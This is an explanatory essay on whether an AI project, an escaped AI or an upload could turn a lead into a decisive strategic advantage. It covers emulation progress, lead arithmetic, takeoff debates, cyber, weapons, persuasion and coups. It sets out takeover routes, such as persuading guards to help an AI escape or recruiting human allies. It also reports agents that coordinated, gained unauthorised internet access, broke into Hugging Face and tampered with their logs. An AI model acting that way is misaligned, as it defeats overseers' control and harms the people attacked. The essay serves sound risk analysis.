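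Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights over computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, an upload can break into other machines and run copies of itself on them, and emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. They favour developing emulation openly, but only if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, since open methods would also help thieves.

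The size of an uploaded mind's file would offer some protection against theft at first. Copying 4 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about five weeks, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run the mind. If better methods shrank the file a thousandfold, copying it would take less than an hour.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that if politics delayed uploading while computers kept improving, the first uploads would be cheap to copy and very fast from the start, and latecomers would have little chance of catching them. Eckersley and Sandberg also think, less confidently, that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more uploads at the start. A hundred different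 uploads starting in the same month would find it harder to follow one leader than a hundred copies of the first upload would.

### How far emulation has come

Nobody has emulated even a worm to the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation. The table shows roughly what researchers had achieved by 2025 and early 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
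|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten maps | About half | Crawls in a simulated body but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Reproduce activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2 percent) | About 1 million | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (under a millionth) | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

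In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 human-scale simulation at Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. The project shows that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but it did not emulate any particular person's brain.

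Mapping has improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report put the cost of checking the wiring of a whole mouse brain by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that swollen tissue, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software could together map a mouse brain in five years for about $100 million, or less than $1.50 a neuron. Nobody has yet combined these methods at close to that scale.

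Estimates for the human brain differ even more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget of $100 billion for a complete human wiring map. The memo estimates that a scan would cost about $4 billion with an optimised set-up that doesn't exist yet.

Even a perfect map of a brain would leave the hardest problem, which is working out how each neuron behaves. That requires recordings of living neurons, and researchers can't take as long over a living brain as they can over dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from worms, fish and flies how structure determines behaviour, and then apply those rules to larger brains. This approach may work, but nobody has shown that it does.

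Learning is even harder to model. Most current models keep the strength of each connection fixed, so they can't form new memories. According to the memo, a human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It would be no use as a researcher, since it couldn't remember how its experiment began. To model learning, scientists would have to watch individual synapses change over hours or days inside a living brain, but their best microscopes destroy tissue the first time it is imaged.

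### Whether AI gets there first

Human-level AI is very likely to arrive before uploaded minds. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation. Schons finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, but expects it in the next few decades rather than the next few years. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. A discovery that made emulation much easier could change the order, but it would have to solve the problems of scanning, neuron behaviour and learning at about the same time.

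Advanced AI could then finish developing uploading quickly. The memo estimates that the first human upload would come at least six months after superintelligent AI, and more likely over a year, because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature and chemically preparing a brain takes several weeks. By then AI would be doing the same work as uploads for a tiny fraction of the cost. The memo therefore concludes that uploads would be of little use during the transition to superintelligence, except perhaps if governments had agreed to halt further AI development and the halt lasted long enough.

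Some people have hoped that uploads could help make AI safe. Salamon presented this idea, as joint work with Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, but also argued that a world of uploads would not be stable. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* raises the concern that the world might have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to uploads and then to a more capable AI.

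Research on emulation could also make AI arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because developers might learn how to build better AI from a partly understood brain long before anyone could upload a person. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg thought the work might not help AI very much, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding its algorithms. The effect would be small at current spending. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would make AI arrive about a day sooner.

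The arguments about copying don't depend on uploads coming first. An AI system is a file that its owner can copy, test, pause and restore, at a much lower cost than an upload. Hanson's falling wages and Shulman's army of identical soldiers could both come from AI. But the AI wouldn't start as a copy of a human mind, so its owner would have to rely on testing alone to determine the copies' goals.

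## When a lead in time becomes a decisive advantage

An agent has to get far ahead of everyone else before it can overpower them. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would get that far ahead. He compares how long the intelligence explosion takes with how far behind the next project is.

If the explosion takes days and the next project is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, many projects go through it at the same time and can learn from each other. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible if the explosion lasts months or years. To estimate the usual lag between projects, he looks at how long nations took to match each other's nuclear weapons and rockets, which was often years. The Soviet Union, for example, built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

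### A four-month lead in numbers

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and improve their software in the same way, but one is four months behind. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as good. This advantage is like having nearly twice as many chips, which would help a lot in business but wouldn't let the leader rule anyone.

If progress is ten times as fast, software doubles about every two weeks, and a four-month lead allows almost nine doublings. The leader's software is then about 470 times as good as the follower's. A follower with ten times as many chips would have only about a fiftieth of the leader's AI labour.

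The table shows the leader's advantage in software quality for other leads. It is simple arithmetic rather than a published forecast.

| Lead | Doubling every 4.5 months | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Four months | 1.9-fold | 6.3-fold | about 470-fold |
| One year | 6.3-fold | about 260-fold | about 100 million-fold |

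The figures for the tenfold pace assume that the leader has kept up that pace for its entire lead. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, a follower four months behind would have a disadvantage of only about 18-fold when progress reached the tenfold pace, because the leader's progress was slower for most of the previous four months. The need to retrain AI could also shrink the gap. In the earlier calculation with three-month generations, a follower one generation behind would have a fivefold disadvantage when the leader reached its tenth generation.

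The gap closes again if the leader reaches a ceiling and the follower keeps improving. Suppose the leader's software stops improving when it is 470 times as good as the follower's, and the follower still doubles its own every two weeks or so. The gap is about 100-fold after one month, 22-fold after two, less than fivefold after three, and gone after four. The leader's advantage therefore lasts about as long as its original lead, and it has to act within that time to gain lasting power.

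A lead over one rival is also much less than a lead over the whole world. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even then the team would produce only about $10 trillion a year, in a world economy that was then roughly $80 trillion. A company that already spends tens of billions would need a much smaller gain in productivity.

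Grace also argued that a project can't leave everyone behind by this route until its own AI does most of the work of improving itself. Before then, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single project

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in an AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else.

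Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help to improve each other. It keeps its best improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Robin Hanson knew of a team trying to pull ahead by improving its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen much of the future of computing before almost anyone else, and his team used its own tools to develop new ones. Despite this lead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

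Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled through time to see a modern computer. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people building and using the tools. If AI is like this, no project working alone can keep up with the rest of the world.

Engelbart's tools are a less convincing comparison for an AI that can do research itself, because they helped people write and share documents but people still had to think of the next tool. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better word processor helps people build the next one only slightly faster, but a better AI researcher could do most of the work of designing its successor.

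Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines two observers, neither of whom has ever seen intelligence, arguing about what early humans might do. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up, because they share 95 percent of their genome with humans and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. In reality, humans built on each other's ideas and chimpanzees took no part. Yudkowsky suggests there might be a threshold at which one missing piece makes the difference between walking and flying. An AI project that found such a piece could suddenly overtake rivals with almost identical systems.

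One commenter objected that chimpanzees fell behind because they couldn't copy the improvements in human brains. Humans can copy each other's inventions, which has limited the lead of the first group to invent something. Hanson had made a similar argument. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else, mainly, he argued, because information leaked more easily.

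A reply in the same discussion argued that improvements to an AI's mind wouldn't spread to people, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. That is a good reason to worry about AIs pulling ahead of humans, but not about one AI pulling ahead of the others, because their developers can copy a better algorithm if they find out how it works.

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and proposed more. The lead tends to be larger if a few crucial choices determine quality or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and smaller if companies share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky added that rivals share more when they have similar values. Engelbart had little reason to hide the computer mouse from other scientists, but AI projects with opposing goals would have strong reasons for secrecy.

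AI's development since then supports parts of both cases. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. But frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips, which makes it very hard for an unknown team to surprise everyone unless somebody finds a far more efficient method.

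Yudkowsky was right that one insight can matter a great deal, and the transformer is a good example. But Google researchers published the design in 2017, and Google's competitors built on it. A major insight gives one company a big lead only if the company recognises its importance and keeps it secret.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that three things are each quite rare: very uneven technical advances, technologies that improve a wide range of abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long. If they were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all three would happen together one time in a thousand. But a reader pointed out that they may not be independent, because an AI that could improve itself would probably also produce uneven advances. Self-improvement would less easily explain secrecy, since a project that met the other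 two conditions would still need to stop its rivals from learning what it had done.

### Christiano on continuous progress

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) reaches a conclusion similar to Hanson's without relying on thousands of small insights. It argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. That AI would already transform the world and provide nearly the same military power, so the first extremely capable AI would appear among companies and armies that already used something almost as good.

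Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

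His argument implies that a leader is less likely to catch everyone unprepared. In the reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, partly because the value of different resources could change abruptly. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 percent if everyone realised that its AI research was worth more than almost anything else. If investors and governments had expected this, they would have built or bought similar resources beforehand.

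Continuous progress can still leave a follower far behind if it is fast enough. In Chan and colleagues' example, a follower four months behind ends up at an 18-fold disadvantage without any sudden jump. A slightly worse AI does come before each better one, but it may be only two weeks older, while a rival could be several months behind.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world.

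Kokotajlo started with military history, though he acknowledged that he was not a historian. He compared military advantage to chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country would have had at least this advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples included Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910, and naval warfare, in which new types of ship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete.

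He reasoned that if 30 years was enough then, 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The remaining question was whether a project could keep such a lead.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that the leading project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project can use all public ideas plus any it has kept secret. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and its nearest rival has 50. The leader has the most ideas to work with, even if it finds only a small fraction of the world's new ones. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones faster, its stock of secret ideas grows faster than its rival's.

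During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop its technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would be better at keeping secrets because it is much smaller than an economy and would have to keep them for only a few years or months. Research might become 100 times as fast without spying speeding up as much. He also noted that AI companies can go for years without making a profit, so they might not have to sell their best ideas.

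Even in his own scenario, the numbers are less favourable than he suggests. He compares a lead that has narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but that would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast. At his 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so only the faster part of his range reaches the 30 years he thinks a takeover requires.

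Kokotajlo never wrote the improved version he had planned because he found a more serious mistake while working on it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If research becomes ten times as fast, the rival finds 100 ideas a year and can close that gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the rival lacks.

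Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

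The 470-fold advantage calculated earlier depends on the same assumption of complete secrecy, because the follower can't use the leader's almost nine doublings until four months later. If 90 percent of that progress came from discoveries that both could use at once, the follower would be only about 0.9 doublings behind. The leader's advantage would fall from 470-fold to 1.9-fold, the same as at today's pace.

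Kokotajlo concluded that his core argument now pointed in nearly the opposite direction, at least when many projects share the progress. He still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible, and that it would probably be enough for one company to have 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of an explosion lasting several years. This isn't obvious, because by the rough arithmetic above, 30 percent secrecy turns a four-month lead into only about a sixfold advantage at ten times the pace. The company could get further ahead if its secret ideas also helped it find more ideas, or if it had far more chips.

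In the discussion of the review, Kokotajlo accepted a commenter's argument that leaks might not speed up as much as AI research. He wasn't sure that this would outweigh the shrinking lead, but still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions. Christiano had agreed that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it.

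### Leads today

The companies at the frontier are close together. In Epoch AI's 2026 comparisons, the company with the top model changes often, and the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. A two-month lead gives a 1.4-fold software advantage at today's pace, or 22-fold if progress is ten times as fast for the whole two months. A lead can therefore become much more important without growing longer, but at the moment there is no reason to expect any particular company to be ahead when the lead matters.

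The best openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone with enough chips can download and run them, which limits how far behind a newcomer has to start. But benchmarks may understate the lag if open models do worse on messy work that is hard to score. Some developers also train their models on the output of better closed ones. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best systems, these developers would lose that source of progress and the lag could grow.

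The order in which companies release models can differ from the order in which they build them. If one company releases a model two months after finishing it, and another releases an equally good model on the same day after six months of testing, the second company had its model four months earlier. It may have used the model in its own research all that time.

Secrecy like this could become more common as AI gets better at research. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in an explosion, using their best systems internally and publishing little. Public comparisons would then be least reliable just when a lead was becoming dangerous. But a company that releases nothing gives up revenue it could spend on chips, and investors might not fund it for long.

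Copying shortens the lead. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them, and competitors can sometimes work out from a product how it was made. Simply learning that an approach works also saves a rival from spending months on approaches that don't.

A thief who stole the trained model could skip much of the work. A model with a trillion parameters stored in one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would still lack the leader's chips and staff. If progress were ten times as fast and the thief needed six weeks to put the model to work, the thief would start at about an eightfold disadvantage, which is still far better than 470-fold, and the theft would be worth repeating. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years to catch up, but it had to build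 factories and produce its own nuclear material, whereas a stolen AI can run on any suitable chips the thief already has.

Differences in computing power alone can make a lead grow. Suppose two companies automate AI research on the same day with equally good software, but one has half as many chips and so can run only half as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.7, as in the fizzling example, the smaller company's research is about 62 percent as fast at any given level of software quality. After a year, it has reached the level the larger company reached after about 7.4 months, so it is about 4.6 months behind. After two years, it is more than nine months behind. Having fewer chips for experiments could slow it even more.

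A lead of this kind might also outlast the software race. A report by the research organisation RAND models two competing economies to examine when economic feedback turns a temporary lead in AI into a lasting limit on the follower's ability to compete. For example, a country with better AI might earn more from it, buy more chips with the money and use them to improve its AI further. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology, in how intensively they use it and in hardware.

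Suppose the leader used its four-month lead to triple its stock of chips. When the follower's software caught up, the leader would still have three times as much AI labour. But in four months the leader would mostly have to buy or rent chips that already existed, and their owners might refuse.

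## Whether the leader could overpower everyone else

A leader could be better than its rivals at every intellectual task and still be unable to make them obey. To dominate other states, it would have to prevent them from retaliating, act effectively in the physical world, and keep control afterwards.

### What control would take

Nuclear weapons make it very hard to prevent retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it both improved military capability too quickly for other states to keep up and undermined their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

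Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the ways that deterrence could fail. A country's leaders might be unable or unwilling to order a second strike, its weapons might not survive the first one, or the retaliation might not hurt the attacker in a way that mattered to it. This last failure could happen, for example, if the attacker had a missile defence system or good enough shelters, or if its ruler didn't care how many people died.

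To destroy the weapons first, an attacker would have to be extremely reliable. If a country had 500 warheads and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, five would survive on average. To have an even chance of leaving none, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.86 percent per warhead. A single flaw that let the attacker disable every weapon at once would change this calculation, but countries can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from other networks. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks that even an early superintelligence might fail to neutralise an arsenal before its owner noticed, and that an attempt could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

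Holding power can be harder than winning it. Mateusz, in a LessWrong post written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. The island is a weak example because no powerful country has much to gain from ruling it. The wars are better evidence, but they mostly show how much a democracy will sacrifice to control a distant country.

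A ruler who relied on machines might face fewer obstacles. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. An agent that didn't mind killing people would also have options that the American government ruled out. Mateusz accepts that an AI might be able to destroy or destabilise civilisation even if it couldn't give one country reliable control over the others.

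Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its owner win with almost no losses. A country that was certain to win a war but expected to lose a few cities would have a decisive strategic advantage, but most governments would probably not use it.

### Cyber operations

An AI that could find flaws in software faster than people could fix them might steal secrets, disrupt factories and slow a rival's AI research. In testimony published as RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre asked what the US government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He warned that this might allow a "splendid first cyber strike".

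Cyberattacks haven't had effects on this scale so far. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules and find enough experts. He expects AI to make cyber operations much more powerful, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

AI has improved very quickly at hacking. Just Security reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, frontier models solved almost no expert-level challenges until mid-2025, but 60 percent of them by late that autumn.

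People with less skill didn't immediately benefit from AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges. But when Sperisen and colleagues compared people with AI agents available in April 2026, they concluded that the agents made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

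An incident in July 2026 showed what agents could do together. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 of its agents cyber evaluations to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible.

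The incident is good evidence that AI agents can carry out a large, coordinated attack without anyone telling them to. But breaking into one company is very far from disabling a country. What novices can do with AI is also weak evidence about world domination, which depends on how far the best attacker is ahead of the best defenders.

That gap may be small. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says most assessments suggest that China already has cyber capabilities like those of the newest frontier models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in mostly digital fields, since both would move at the speed of AI.

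The attacker still has the advantage of surprise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber capabilities as likely first-strike weapons and adds that successful defence doesn't discourage attackers. A leader might therefore do a lot of damage on the first day and much less after its victims had repaired their systems. This would help it dominate the world only if it used the disruption to gain a more lasting advantage, such as a longer lead. If cyberattacks delayed every rival's AI research by a year, a four-month lead would become a sixteen-month lead.

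### Military research

Superhuman scientists and engineers could also design better weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give missile defences, drones and highly destructive cyberweapons as examples. They think the ability to keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon. By the time a rival learned to counter one weapon, it would already face the next.

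Pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be things people can already imagine and would otherwise build in 20 to 50 years, because those should be easier to reach than completely unknown technologies. He notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, although Wells didn't know how they would work. If Pimpale is right, governments could prepare for some of the most likely weapons in advance.

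After designing a weapon, engineers have to test it, set up production, and get it to work with the rest of the armed forces. Suppose a new weapon would normally take ten years, three for design and seven for testing and manufacturing. If AI made design instantaneous but didn't affect the rest, the weapon would still take seven years. To finish within a four-month lead, the leader would have to do the testing and manufacturing 21 times as fast as usual.

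AI would probably speed up some of that work by simulating tests or running factories more efficiently. A 21-fold speed-up is much harder to believe, especially for the first weapon, when the leader would still depend on ordinary factories and suppliers. Better software for existing drones, sensors and missiles would be quicker to deploy. It could make a strong army much stronger within months, but it would help a company or an escaped AI much less, since neither starts with an army.

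The leader might also have to choose between threatening its rivals and surprising them. Pimpale separates capabilities that still work after their owner reveals them from those that work only while secret. A government with the first kind might get its way by threats alone. A secret weapon is useless as a threat because revealing it lets the target prepare, so its owner has to use it to benefit from it. An advantage based on secret weapons would therefore be more likely to cause a war.

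Some weapons could also make attack much easier than defence. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to make, distribute and give to each patient. AI could speed up the design of both without removing this imbalance. But being able to kill huge numbers of people is not the same as being able to rule them. Pimpale points out that a weapon that killed 99 percent of humanity might appeal to a terrorist group but would not be an option for a democratic country.

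### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need new weapons to overpower the others if its economy became far larger than all of theirs combined. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, and AI lets its output double every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. It would produce about 71 percent of world output after three years, 90 percent after five and more than 99 percent after ten.

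This calculation assumes that nobody else adopts the technology. If the rest of the world also began doubling its output every year, but a year later, the leader's share would rise to 39 percent in the first year and then stay there.

This result changes if growth keeps accelerating. If the leader's first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time, a one-year head start gives it about 53 percent of world output after three years and 74 percent after four, even though everyone else follows the same path. Forethought has argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way without seizing anyone's territory. The argument relies on the same kind of growth as the standard models of an intelligence explosion, but applies it to the whole economy.

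The obvious limit on the leader's growth is construction time. To double its output every year, a country would have to double its power supply, factories and mines almost as quickly, and a single chip factory normally takes years to build. Robots that could build more robots might eventually remove this limit, but the leader would have to build the first generation with existing factories.

Other countries would also have some control over what the leading country could buy, because no country makes everything it needs for advanced chips. If the leader's suppliers realised that another few years of trade would leave them powerless, they might cut it off. But they might also keep trading for the profits, particularly if none believed that its own refusal would make much difference.

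Even a country with 90 percent of world output wouldn't automatically control the others, because a small nuclear power could still threaten terrible damage if anyone invaded. But the small country's threat to use those weapons wouldn't be very credible if it only wanted to stop a neighbour from building factories on the neighbour's own land. Economic growth is probably the slowest of the four channels, but it is also the hardest to deter. A large enough economy might eventually pay for missile defences that would make the smaller country's arsenal useless.

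### Persuasion

A leader that could persuade people to help would need less force. Chan and colleagues worry that someone with secret access to a frontier system could use it to influence key decision-makers. The AI might study an official's speeches, find out what worried her and prepare a different argument for each of her advisers.

But people might grant even a very persuasive AI only small favours. Someone who would give $20 to a stranger's cause might never hand over a password, let alone betray a government. Officials can also consult colleagues, refuse to talk to the AI, or ask another AI to look for flaws in its arguments.

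Whether persuasion works depends a lot on how many people have to agree. If a plot needs all ten of a country's senior commanders, and the AI has an even chance of persuading each one independently, it succeeds about one time in a thousand. If it needs only one of a hundred guards to leave a door open, and has a 5 percent chance with each, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, provided none of the other guards reports it. Persuasion therefore seems more dangerous as a way to steal a secret or help an AI escape than as a way to take over a government. Automating the commanders' jobs would remove this limit, which is another reason to worry about automated armies.

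### Conquests by small forces

Small groups have sometimes conquered large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs.

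Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a real advantage in battle, but the Spaniards didn't win alone. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought alongside Cortés, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, before the final siege, and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, which began after their father died, probably in an epidemic.

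Disease can't explain the British conquest of India, where Europeans often died of local diseases. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of around 50,000. Much of the larger army never fought because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with the Company. The Company then used Indian soldiers and taxes to gain control of most of the subcontinent, but this took about a century.

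These cases weaken the argument that a small group could never rule a large population, but they also show that such a group needs allies. An AI could look for people with a grievance or an ambition, as Cortés and the Company did, and offer them money, information or victory over an old enemy. Each group might accept because it feared its neighbour more than it feared the AI, even though the conquerors' allies often ended up as their subjects.

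But the conquistadors had advantages that a leader in AI wouldn't have. The Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about Spain, had little time to copy its weapons, and couldn't attack it at home. Today's major powers watch each other closely and can destroy each other's cities. A sudden, secret intelligence explosion would make the leader's position more like that of the conquistadors, while a gradual one would give other countries more time to copy the leader or unite against it.

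### Whether power depends on intelligence

People who doubt that superintelligence would lead to domination often point out that the cleverest people don't rule the world. A president has power because soldiers and officials follow orders, and a billionaire has it because others accept her money. A brilliant physicist without money or people who follow his orders can't do much to stop the police from arresting him. If power depends mostly on resources and cooperation, extra intelligence may not add much to it.

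Differences between people are a poor guide to what superintelligence could do, however. A brilliant physicist has one body and 24 hours in a day, whereas a superintelligent system could run as millions of copies, each expert in law, finance and engineering. It could use those skills to acquire money and persuade people to cooperate. Similarly, humans dominate other animals partly because our intelligence allowed us to build weapons and organise large groups.

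But that took humans a very long time, and nobody was trying to stop us. An AI that started with no money or machines of its own would have to acquire them while its owners could still turn it off. The objection is therefore a strong argument against the idea that a newly built superintelligence would immediately rule the world.

The objection that a leader would lack resources is much weaker if the leader is a government, or an AI that a government has put in charge of its factories and weapons. Such a leader already has the resources and needs intelligence only to use them more effectively. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled such a system would also gain power over their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A coup avoids some of the hardest problems of conquering the world, because a government can't easily use its nuclear weapons against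 a coup at home.

### Sabotage before the leader is ready

Rivals that expect to lose their independence have a strong reason to act before the leader can overpower them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that major powers will threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

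A country could try to stop a rival from building a dominant AI, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down. Since each country could do this to the others, none could expect to finish such a project undisturbed.

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, which depends on retaliation after an attack. MAIM instead depends on stopping a project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

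For the threat to work, a country must know what its rival is doing, be able to damage the project, and recognise when the project has become dangerous enough to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the first two as conditions for stability, with every side needing enough visibility and enough ability to carry out sabotage.

Rivals could probably damage today's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that putting them underground would be very difficult. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most AI companies is weak. Fixing these problems would take money and time that a company could otherwise spend on research.

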